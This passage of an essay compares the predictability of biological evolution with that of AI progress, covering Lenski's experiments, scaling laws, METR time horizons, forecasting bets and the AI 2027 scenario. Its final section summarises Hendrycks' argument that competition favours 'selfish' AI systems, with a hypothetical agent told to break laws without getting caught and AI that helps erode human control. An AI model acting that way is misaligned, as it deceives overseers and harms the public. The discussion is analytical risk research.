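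New abilities are much harder to forecast. The liquid in Lenski's flasks contains citrate, added to bind metals, which *E. coli* ordinarily cannot feed on when oxygen is present. After about 15 years, one of the twelve populations began to feed on it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 30 years it was still the only one.

To find out why the change took so long, Zachary Blount and his colleagues in Lenski's laboratory, who described it in 2008, revived frozen bacteria from different stages of that population's history and let them evolve again. Trillions of cells of the ancestor, and of samples from the first 15,000 generations, produced no citrate users, but some of the later samples did. The population had evidently acquired at least one mutation that made the later step possible. Nobody in 1988 could have predicted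 that this would happen, or in which flask. But the ability isn't always so rare. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained dozens of citrate-using strains within about 100 generations, under conditions that favoured the ability more directly.

Losing an ability is easier to predict than gaining one, as Mas, Lagadeuc and Vandenkoornhuyse (2020) argue in *Reflections on the Predictability of Evolution*. They imagine a microbe that can take up ten nutrients but lives where only one is available. We can expect it to specialise in that one and, in time, lose the machinery for the other nine, because mutations that damage unused genes do no harm. We can't predict from this argument that it will evolve the ability to take up an eleventh.

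### Gould and Conway Morris

The citrate story fits an argument that the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He thought that if the tape of life were rewound to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil deposit about 500 million years old, and played again, the outcome would be completely different. The Burgess animals had a wide range of body plans, most of which died out, and Gould could see nothing about the survivors that would have let an observer pick them out in advance. One of the animals was *Pikaia*, a small swimmer that he took for an early relative of the vertebrates. If it had died out too, there might have been no fish and no mammals. Even if the tape were replayed a million times, he doubted "that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

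Gould called this dependence on history *contingency*. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* separates two ideas in his use of the word. One is that unpredictable events, such as an asteroid impact, open some paths and close others. The other is that a later step may be possible only because of an earlier one. Lenski's flasks are protected from catastrophes like an asteroid impact, but Blount's replays are a clear case of a step that depended on earlier ones.

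The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who had also studied the Burgess fossils, came to the opposite view. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution has "surprisingly few choices." His evidence is *convergence*, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Madagascar's frogs include burrowers, tree-dwellers and torrent-dwellers that closely resemble frogs in Asia. Its poisonous frogs have no Asian counterpart but resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Among the two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend, he counts at least two origins of flight and perhaps four. Orgogozo adds that at least 49 animal lineages have evolved light-detecting organs, and that Australia's marsupials include counterparts of the wolf, the anteater and the flying squirrel.

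Conway Morris accepts that the mutations behind the citrate result were luck. But he points out that most other microbes can use citrate, and that *E. coli* does so in nature when it picks up the necessary genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange. He concludes that the contingency in Lenski's flask is genuine "but of only parochial relevance."

This reply changes what we are trying to predict. Lenski's group wanted to know whether a given population would acquire the ability, while Conway Morris considers whether some microbe would. Both can be right, because one population in twelve acquired it, which is poor support for a forecast about a given population but good support for one about microbes in general. However, he chose the broader description after he knew the result. If defenders of convergence may always move to a wider group or a looser standard of similarity,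 they can always find a description under which evolution repeated itself.

Orgogozo points out a related weakness. Biologists usually collect striking cases of convergence and then look for a feature of the environment that the species share. White animals in snowy places seem an obvious example, but the snow flea is conspicuously dark against the snow. Biologists suppose that it needs to absorb sunlight and has few predators. They may be right, but nobody can use a list that leaves out the exceptions to calculate how often evolution repeats itself. A proper test would specify the environment first and then count all the lineages that live in it.

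Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, compared ten lineages of fish that have moved into springs full of hydrogen sulphide, a gas that poisons most animals. For each of the 45 possible pairs of lineages, they counted how many genes had become more or less active in both. Fish from springs with similar temperature, chemistry and climate had changed in more similar ways. Relatedness made no difference, although the researchers had expected close relatives to have converged most. Some differences between lineages that look like luck may therefore come from unmeasured differences in their surroundings.

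The experiments support Conway Morris on broad measures such as fitness and on the genes involved, and Gould on which population acquires a new ability and when. They do not settle the larger dispute, because both men were writing about the whole history of life, including mass extinctions and changes of body plan that experiments in flasks cannot reproduce.

### Stick insects in the wild

Outside the laboratory, biologists seldom have more than one or two populations to watch. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* (Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) covers ten populations of a Californian stick insect, *Timema cristinae*, which is either plain green or green with a white stripe. The plain insects are hard to see on a broad-leaved shrub, and the striped ones on a shrub with needle-like leaves. Over 30 years the researchers and their predecessors recorded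 nearly 50,000 insects. Because the populations live far apart and the insects travel little, each population counts as a separate run of the same process.

In all ten populations, striped insects tended to become rarer the year after they became more common, and vice versa. This is probably because birds learn to look for whichever form is common, which gives the rare form an advantage. But any number that fluctuates at random also tends to fall after a high value, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that selection caused it. The researchers therefore placed insects on bushes in mixtures ranging from 5 to 95 per cent striped and counted how many of each form survived. The more common the striped form was, the worse it fared. They calculated from these results that the population on the needle-leaved shrub should settle at about 75 per cent striped, close to the average of 70 per cent in the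 wild.

Selection that favours the rare form should, on its own, make the swings die down. In the wild the swings persisted, and they were 1.3 to 2.7 times as large as this selection and chance together would produce. Some further cause keeps disturbing the populations, and Nosil and colleagues do not yet know what it is. So they could forecast the long-run average and the direction of the next change far better than the size of that change.

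A longer span of time makes a bigger difference. A related species, *Timema podura*, separated from *T. cristinae* millions of years ago and feeds on the same two kinds of shrub. On the needle-leaved one, it is camouflaged by its grey or brown color and has never evolved a stripe. Striped *T. cristinae* survived better than dark ones on this shrub, so the stripe may well be the better disguise. But *T. podura* lacks at least one of the large DNA rearrangements that go with the stripe in *T. cristinae*. A biologist who knew only the shrub and the birds could have predicted some form of camouflage, but to predict the stripe she would also have had to know which mutations would occur.

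### Forecasting influenza

The people who choose influenza vaccines need to predict how the virus will change, not just that it will. Twice a year the World Health Organization selects strains for the next vaccine, about 12 months before the season it is meant for, because the usual method of growing the virus in eggs takes six to eight months. In the fastest-changing type, A/H3N2, three or four amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) change each year in hemagglutinin, the surface protein that our immune systems learn to recognise. A few such changes can make the chosen strain a poor match for the virus in circulation.

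Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, tested a computer model that forecasts how a viral population will evolve. The model estimates the fitness of each circulating variant from how quickly its branch of the family tree is growing and how many harmful mutations it carries, then projects each variant's share of the population forward. The researchers ran the model on past seasons and measured the average difference, in amino acids, between the viruses it projected and those that later circulated. With sequences that arrived three months late, as was typical before the Covid-19 pandemic, the difference was about 6.8 amino acids for forecasts a year ahead, 5.0 for six months and 3.9 for three months. Shorter-range forecasts were also more consistent.

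Forecasts of how common a whole *clade* (a group of viruses with a recent common ancestor) would become were usually off by less than 30 percentage points, but some were off by as much as 80, even though the virus is one of the most closely watched organisms in the world. Wortel and colleagues estimate that such forecasts are useful up to about a year ahead.

Hayek would have blamed missing data, and we can test that explanation here. Huddleston and Bedford repeated their forecasts as if laboratories had shared sequences after one month instead of three. The error three months ahead fell from 3.9 to 3.3 amino acids, but the error a year ahead hardly changed. Even with no delay, the one-year error would have been about 6.5. The main trouble is that the model ranks existing variants, and within a year the virus acquires new mutations. The researchers recommend shortening the forecast horizon,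 which newer vaccines could cut to six months because they are faster to produce.

### When biologists did predict particular forms

Biologists have occasionally predicted a particular organism or behaviour before anyone had observed it. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar, *Angraecum sesquipedale*, whose nectar lies at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He found that the flower gives up its pollen only if an insect pushes its tongue down to the base, and concluded that Madagascar must have moths with tongues 25 to 28 centimetres long. Some entomologists ridiculed him. In 1867 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, told naturalists to look for the moth as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. Zoologists described it in 1903, and in the 1990s the biologist Lutz Wasserthal documented it visiting the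 orchid and carrying its pollen.

Darwin's successful prediction of a long-tongued moth depended on much more than natural selection. He had measured the flower and knew from other orchids how insects carry pollen, and Wallace could point to an African hawkmoth with a tongue more than seven inches long. The prediction also did not favour his theory over its main rival then. The Duke of Argyll, who saw the orchid as evidence of a creator's purpose, could have predicted the moth just as well, since a creator who designed the flower would presumably have provided a pollinator. Natural selection did offer an explanation of why the flower's tube and the moth's tongue had become so long. Orchids with slightly longer tubes force moths to press closer to the pollen, and moths with slightly longer tongues reach more nectar, so each lengthens in response to the other.

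Ants, bees and termites include *eusocial* species, in which a few individuals breed and the others spend their lives helping them. In the mid-1970s, biologists knew of no eusocial mammal, but the American zoologist Richard Alexander predicted in lectures what one would be like. He reasoned from termites that it could evolve only where a family had a safe, expandable nest and plenty of food close by. It would probably be a burrowing tropical rodent that lived in hard clay soil and ate large underground tubers. After a lecture in Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that he had just described the naked mole-rat of East Africa. Jennifer Jarvis, who kept these animals in Cape Town, reported in 1981 that a colony has a single breeding female.

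Zoologists had named the naked mole-rat in 1842, so Alexander predicted only its way of life. He drew on detailed knowledge of the circumstances in which insects had become eusocial. He described what a eusocial mammal would be like if one existed, and did not claim that evolution was bound to produce one. We should trust this story a little less than Darwin's, because Darwin published his prediction in a book, whereas Alexander's is known mainly from later accounts by people who knew the outcome.

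One of evolutionary theory's best predictions is that most animals produce about as many sons as daughters, even where a few males do nearly all the mating. The English statistician Ronald Fisher explained why in 1930. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears.

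In 1967 the English biologist William Hamilton saw that this argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population. In some tiny wasps, several females lay their eggs in one place, and the young mate there before the daughters fly off. Brothers then compete mainly with one another, and a mother wastes eggs if she lays many sons. If n females share a site, Hamilton calculated that the proportion of sons should be:

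r = (n − 1) / (2n)

For two females, this gives one son in every four offspring. We can check this with two wasps that lay 20 eggs each. If both lay 5 sons and 15 daughters, each has 15 daughters of her own, and her sons father the young of half of the 30 daughters at the site, so her score is 15 + 15 = 30. If one switches to 6 sons and 14 daughters, she scores 14 plus six elevenths of 29, or about 29.8. With 4 sons and 16 daughters, she scores 16 plus four ninths of 31, which is also about 29.8. Neither wasp can do better by changing, so selection should hold the proportion there. As n grows, r approaches one half, which is Fisher's result.

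Biologists have since counted the offspring of many such wasps. In the 1980s Allen Herre found that wasps breeding inside Panamanian figs produce mostly daughters when one female enters a fig alone, and a larger share of sons as more females enter. The proportions followed the direction and rough shape of Hamilton's curve but did not always match its exact values. His formula requires only how many females share a site and where their young mate, both of which biologists can observe, and it applies to species he had never heard of. A believer in design might have expected Darwin's moth, but would have had no particular reason to expect one in four of a wasp's offspring to be sons.

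### How biologists can test a tendency

Hamilton's formula is testable because there are hundreds of species of fig wasp, and the number of females per fig varies within each species. Life as a whole has evolved only once, as Popper said, but many of its millions of lineages have faced the same problem separately. Biologists must make sure the cases are independent, because related species may have inherited a feature from the same ancestor. Tobler's group therefore reconstructed the fishes' family tree and corrected their statistics for it.

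Where nature does not provide enough separate cases, biologists can create them. Lenski kept twelve populations of *E. coli* and could see that all of them tended to become fitter, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate. If he had kept only that one, he might have concluded that *E. coli* tends to do this in such a flask. He also froze samples, which let Blount repeat part of that history from a chosen point.

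Fossils test claims about the order in which things happened. By the 1990s palaeontologists knew of fish with limb-like fins from about 385 million years ago and of four-legged animals from about 365 million years ago. Neil Shubin, Ted Daeschler and their colleagues therefore looked for an intermediate form in stream deposits of an age between the two. In 2004, after several expeditions to the Canadian Arctic, they found *Tiktaalik*, which had scales and fins like a fish but also a neck and wrist-like bones. In 2010 another team reported what look like the footprints of four-legged animals in Polish rocks about 390 million years old. If that team is right, four-legged animals lived well before *Tiktaalik*, and its discoverers found the kind of creature they expected in rocks too young to contain the transition itself.

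## Which parts of AI progress have been predicted, and which have not?

Lenski's group could forecast how much fitter their bacteria would become, but not which flask would produce a new ability. Similarly, AI researchers can often forecast a large model's average error before they train it, but they have repeatedly failed to foresee what the model would be able to do. Forecasts of when AI would pass a given test have mostly given dates that were too late, while progress has so far been slower than the best-known scenario of rapid progress predicted.

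### Average error

The basic scaling law relates a model's loss to the computation spent on training it. But developers can spend computation on a larger network or on more text, and the basic law does not tell them which is better. To find out, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They then fitted this formula:

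L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. E is the lowest error any model can reach. The middle term is the error from having too small a network, and the last term is the error from having too little text. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

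Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993, with most of the error above the floor coming from the shortage of text. Training compute grows roughly with N × D, so with about the same compute DeepMind could train a network a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss would then be 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, which removes nearly a fifth of the error above the floor.

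DeepMind trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on almost every test. Predicting this was risky in Popper's sense, because laboratories had mostly been putting extra computation into larger networks. The improvement in loss, from 1.993 to 1.936, looks tiny. It raises the typical probability that the model gives the correct next token from 13.6 to 14.4 per cent. Yet the score on a widely used exam covering 57 subjects rose from 60 to 68 per cent.

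The constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024), three of whom later wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reconstructed DeepMind's data from its published graphs and found that the formula fit the data poorly with the original constants. With their corrected constants, the formula still predicts that Chinchilla outperforms Gopher, but by a smaller margin.

OpenAI's researchers accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, the company's flagship model of 2023, by fitting a power law to models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

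### Particular abilities

Ganguli and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's arithmetic could improve suddenly even as its loss fell smoothly. Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

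In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) asked whether the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer earns credit only if every token is right. The model then earns credit for a five-token answer with probability p^5.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that a 5-token answer is right | Chance that a 10-token answer is right |
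|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |

A model that improves steadily on single tokens will seem to learn long answers all at once if only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

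All-or-nothing scoring explains why many jumps look so abrupt, but knowing this only partly restores predictability. Users often need the whole answer to be right, so a forecaster who knows that partial credit is rising must still work out when whole answers will become reliable. Forecasters can do this for arithmetic because they know roughly how many tokens an answer has. For an ability such as finding a flaw in a contract, nobody knows what the separate steps are or how likely a model is to get each one right. Some jumps may also be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when scored with continuous metrics.

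OpenAI tested how well it could forecast a model's abilities in addition to its loss. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI researchers recorded predictions of how well it would solve a set of short programming problems. They left out the 15 hardest and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its result. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

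Forecasters have since become more selective about what they predict. In 2025, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance grouped test questions by how performance on them changed with model size, and set aside those that showed no regular pattern. They extrapolated performance on the rest to estimate the score on the full test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, their average error across eight tests was less than two percentage points. The method works because it relies on questions on which performance changes predictably, so it offers little help in predicting an ability that no smaller model shows.

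In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic forecast harmful responses that may be too rare to appear in testing. A developer may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to people who send billions. For each test request, the researchers estimated how likely the model was to respond in a harmful way, such as by helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows, so they could forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Hydrologists use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records. Both methods require the forecaster to know what kind of event to look for.

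### Time horizons

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability with the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs each model on every task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. A 50 per cent horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model itself may take much less time, or more.

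Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that it might have grown faster in 2024. METR revised the measurements in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using 228 tasks instead of 170. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. METR fitted the growth rate to three periods, and the choice of period makes a large difference to any forecast:

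| Period fitted | Doubling time | A 320-minute horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 92 hours |

The last column extends each line. Extending the original line, which doubles every seven months, has already given a forecast that was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so the best model should have reached about three hours a year later. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. More recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

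The measure then began to fail because the models had become too good at the tasks. To find where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails, and too few were left. Its revised set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14.5 hours, but said the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026 it corrected an assumption in its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast that the horizon would reach, say, 40 hours by a given date could therefore come true without METR being able to confirm it.

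Researchers also disagree about why the horizon grows exponentially. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work a task contains. If the chance is 13 per cent per hour, the system completes about half of all five-hour tasks. If developers reduce it to 6.5 per cent, the horizon rises to about ten hours. So the horizon doubles whenever the failure rate halves. The model fits the early data well, but it does not explain why the failure rate should halve every few months.

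Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attribute the growth in AI time horizons to computation, which has also increased exponentially. If they are right, the trend should slow when companies increase their spending more slowly, and extrapolating the fitted line would not predict that slowdown.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed for years about how abruptly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects a fast but fairly continuous climb, with the world economy doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks the economy could look fairly normal until shortly before a system far beyond human ability appears. In late 2021 they spent hours looking for a question they disagreed on that would be answered within a few years.

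Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best school students solve six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Both thought it unlikely, and Yudkowsky's advantage was that he would be less surprised if it happened.

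They also worked out in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16 per cent chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8 per cent, so a win would favour Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit. If no AI won gold, the ratio would favour Christiano by only 92/84, which is about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit. One commenter objected that even this gave too much weight to a question that neither man had studied for long, and Christiano largely agreed.

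In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal-level scores. *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold at the world's most prestigious maths* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reports that each company's model solved five of the six problems. OpenAI, which had not entered the contest, graded its model's answers itself. The organisers certified only DeepMind's result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). According to a comment under the post, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

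Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his rules was usually the sixth. Neither model solved the sixth problem in 2025. He had said beforehand that he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem.

A gold medal is also a rather arbitrary threshold. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calls medals a "fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do. People and AI systems also find different problems hard. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 gold required 35 points, and OpenAI's model scored exactly 35. With slightly different problems or contestants, DeepMind's systems could have settled the bet in 2024,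 or OpenAI's model could have missed gold in 2025.

Christiano had warned that the bet would provide little evidence about his method of extending trends, because AI's Olympiad results showed hardly any trend to extend. But he did say that a gold medal might lead him to raise his probability of an AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Because he said this in advance, he could not later dismiss the medal as irrelevant, which made the bet more useful than its modest stakes suggest.

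### Panels of forecasters

Like Christiano, other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier contests. The typical expert expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, and the typical superforecaster in 2035. In its 2025 review of the near-term forecasts, the institute found that the superforecasters had given only about a 2 per cent chance to a gold medal by then, and the experts nearly 9 per cent. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

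Another set of forecasts went wrong even faster. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a test of school competition problems. The professional forecasters' middle estimate for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, and the actual best score was 50.3 per cent. Steinhardt also asked his student Alexander Wei to forecast the July 2025 score. Wei predicted 30 per cent and thought everyone else was too optimistic. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces his July 2025 announcement of OpenAI's Olympiad result, in which he recalled this forecast.

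A benchmark score can be harder to predict than loss, even when it is an average over thousands of problems, because it also depends on which techniques developers use. Google's researchers reached 50 per cent on MATH partly by training their model further on scientific papers, having it write out its reasoning, and taking the most common answer from many attempts. We can use a scaling law to predict what will happen if developers keep doing the same thing on a larger scale, but the MATH forecasters also had to guess which new techniques people would find and how much companies would spend.

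The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent results on AI tests suggest the panel's median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters can't correct for this simply by moving every expert estimate earlier. *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than most experts did, and progress has been slower than it predicted.

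### *AI 2027* and its grades

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. It is a month-by-month scenario in which unreliable AI assistants appear in mid-2025 and a system as good as the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. AI systems then take over AI research, and by the end of that year they far exceed human ability. *AI 2027* gives numbers for many of the steps. For example, it forecast that by mid-2025 an AI system would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which systems repair real software. The best score that summer was about 75 per cent.

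In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the pace of events with the pace in their story. They did not treat every miss as a refutation, since a story with so many details was almost certain to be wrong somewhere. They found that progress on the quantities they had forecast was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the 65 per cent pace continued, the AI programmer that the story places 23 months after publication would arrive after about 35 months, in early 2028.

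This is a sensible way to learn from a detailed forecast, though the results behind the 65 per cent figure varied widely between measures. The authors also graded their own work, and it is easier to be generous about a qualitative prediction than about a test score. Above all, the 2025 predictions concern the least controversial part of the forecast. The steps that matter most come after AI systems begin to speed up AI research, and a grade for 2025 is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right about those.

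### The smooth curve found afterwards

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky saw it as a jump that people like Christiano would not have expected, while Christiano thought the jump was modest. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on a rating scale based on wins and losses. DeepMind's best program of 2017 was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate. Christiano first thought that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend, but after checking the figures and allowing for DeepMind's faster computers, he settled on about ten.

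Yudkowsky complained that this kind of argument can never be proved wrong. "Trend lines permit anything," he wrote, because after a surprise someone can always find a measure on which it was on schedule. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made the same objection to Christiano's view, arguing that a more or less straight line will always fit some measure, group or period.

A smooth measure chosen after a jump in performance may teach us something about the cause, but its smoothness is not a successful forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues, for instance, showed that arithmetic performance improved smoothly by choosing a new way of scoring it after everyone had seen the jump. In the case of Go, Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it to make AlphaGo look normal.

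Christiano also had a reason for expecting smooth progress in some fields but not others. Where many people spend heavily to improve something, they find the easy gains early, and later gains come in small steps. Before DeepMind, most work on Go programs came from individuals and small teams, so a rich laboratory could leap ahead. Christiano's view therefore rules out a similar leap in a field where companies already spend enormous sums. If a defender explained every leap by saying that investment must have been too low, without measuring the investment separately, the view would no longer rule out such leaps.

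Yudkowsky's other objection was that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons is larger or smaller than the last by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.999, a single neutron will on average have practically no descendants after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, it will have about 22,000. A tiny, continuous change in the factor can therefore make the reactor's power explode. Yudkowsky suspects that AI's ability to improve itself has such a threshold, so that we can learn little from smooth curves before the threshold about what happens after it.

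Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had refuted people like Christiano but would not name anything the two expected differently. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, including test scores, wages, industry sizes and income from programming assistants. Yudkowsky answered that he knew little about the period before the end and could not have predicted in 2015 that Go, rather than something else, would break its trend. He was willing in principle to bet that some trends in a large set would break upward, but the two never agreed on a set or on odds.

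In a comment on the bet, Yudkowsky pointed out that he had listed events that were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a four-year doubling of the world economy or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but he admitted that this was unsatisfying because, if Yudkowsky is right, the bet pays out only when the world is about to end. Christiano also argued that if two theories give the same probability to everything that happens before a certain point, events before that point cannot favour either theory. Yudkowsky could still be right about what comes later, but he could not claim past events as evidence for his view.

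### Extending a line and explaining it

Scaling laws predict well partly because they predict only the loss, or average error, of a model of a given size trained on a given amount of text. The company chooses the size and the amount. Forecasts on harder questions, such as the Olympiad bet, the MATH forecasts and *AI 2027*, also depended on those choices, on techniques not yet invented, and on how much a lower loss would improve performance on a particular task. An error about any of these could ruin the forecast. This is why a scaling law can predict loss precisely over a thousandfold increase in computation, while a forecast of next year's test scores can be off by a factor of four.

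Averaging helps prediction only when what we average over stays the same. METR's time horizon also summarises many tasks, yet its doubling time has changed from about seven months to about four. Nobody could have foreseen this change from the trend line alone, because the line doesn't show what kept the doubling time constant.

The DeepMind formula does a little better, because a developer can use it to predict what she will gain from more text without a larger network, and DeepMind acted on this when it built Chinchilla. But it is still a fitted curve, and it doesn't explain why the exponents are 0.34 and 0.28 or show whether they would be the same for a different kind of network. Lenski's group could predict which populations would improve faster because they also had a model of the causes.

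An explanation of the growth of time horizons would need a similar extra prediction. If computation is the cause, horizons should grow more slowly when spending does, and a laboratory with little computation should fall behind at a rate we can calculate. If better training methods matter more, a laboratory with good methods and modest resources should keep up. Comparing laboratories this way requires tasks long enough to show where the best models fail, and in May 2026 METR did not have enough of them.

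## What could give AI development lasting tendencies?

The growth of time horizons, like any other direction in which AI seems to be moving, is only a trend until someone establishes what causes it. Writers on AI have proposed several causes that might keep operating however much the systems change, including competition among the systems, the usefulness of power for almost any goal, the way training shapes a model, and the limits that technology and markets place on inventors. Some of these causes would rule out much less than their supporters think.

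### Selection among AI systems

In 1970 the American biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ, they must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must inherit some of what made their parents successful. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to anything that people or machines copy.

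Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Many companies build many different systems. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and code. Some systems spread further than others because customers prefer them and competitors imitate them. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Google's Chrome gained features users wanted, Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft eventually built a browser on the same foundation as Chrome.

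Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, then argues that *selfish* traits will spread. He means traits that help a system to propagate at the expense of others, whether or not it intends harm. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. Similarly, suppose one company orders its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor orders its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus a few profitable illegal ones, so it will tend to win business, and others will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, also counts it as selfish when an AI helps people to build systems that are more intelligent but harder to understand, because people then have less control.

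Hendrycks thinks we can predict such traits without knowing how future systems will work, much as Darwin described selection long before anyone knew about DNA. To describe selection in general terms he relies on an equation by George Price. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it reduces to:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

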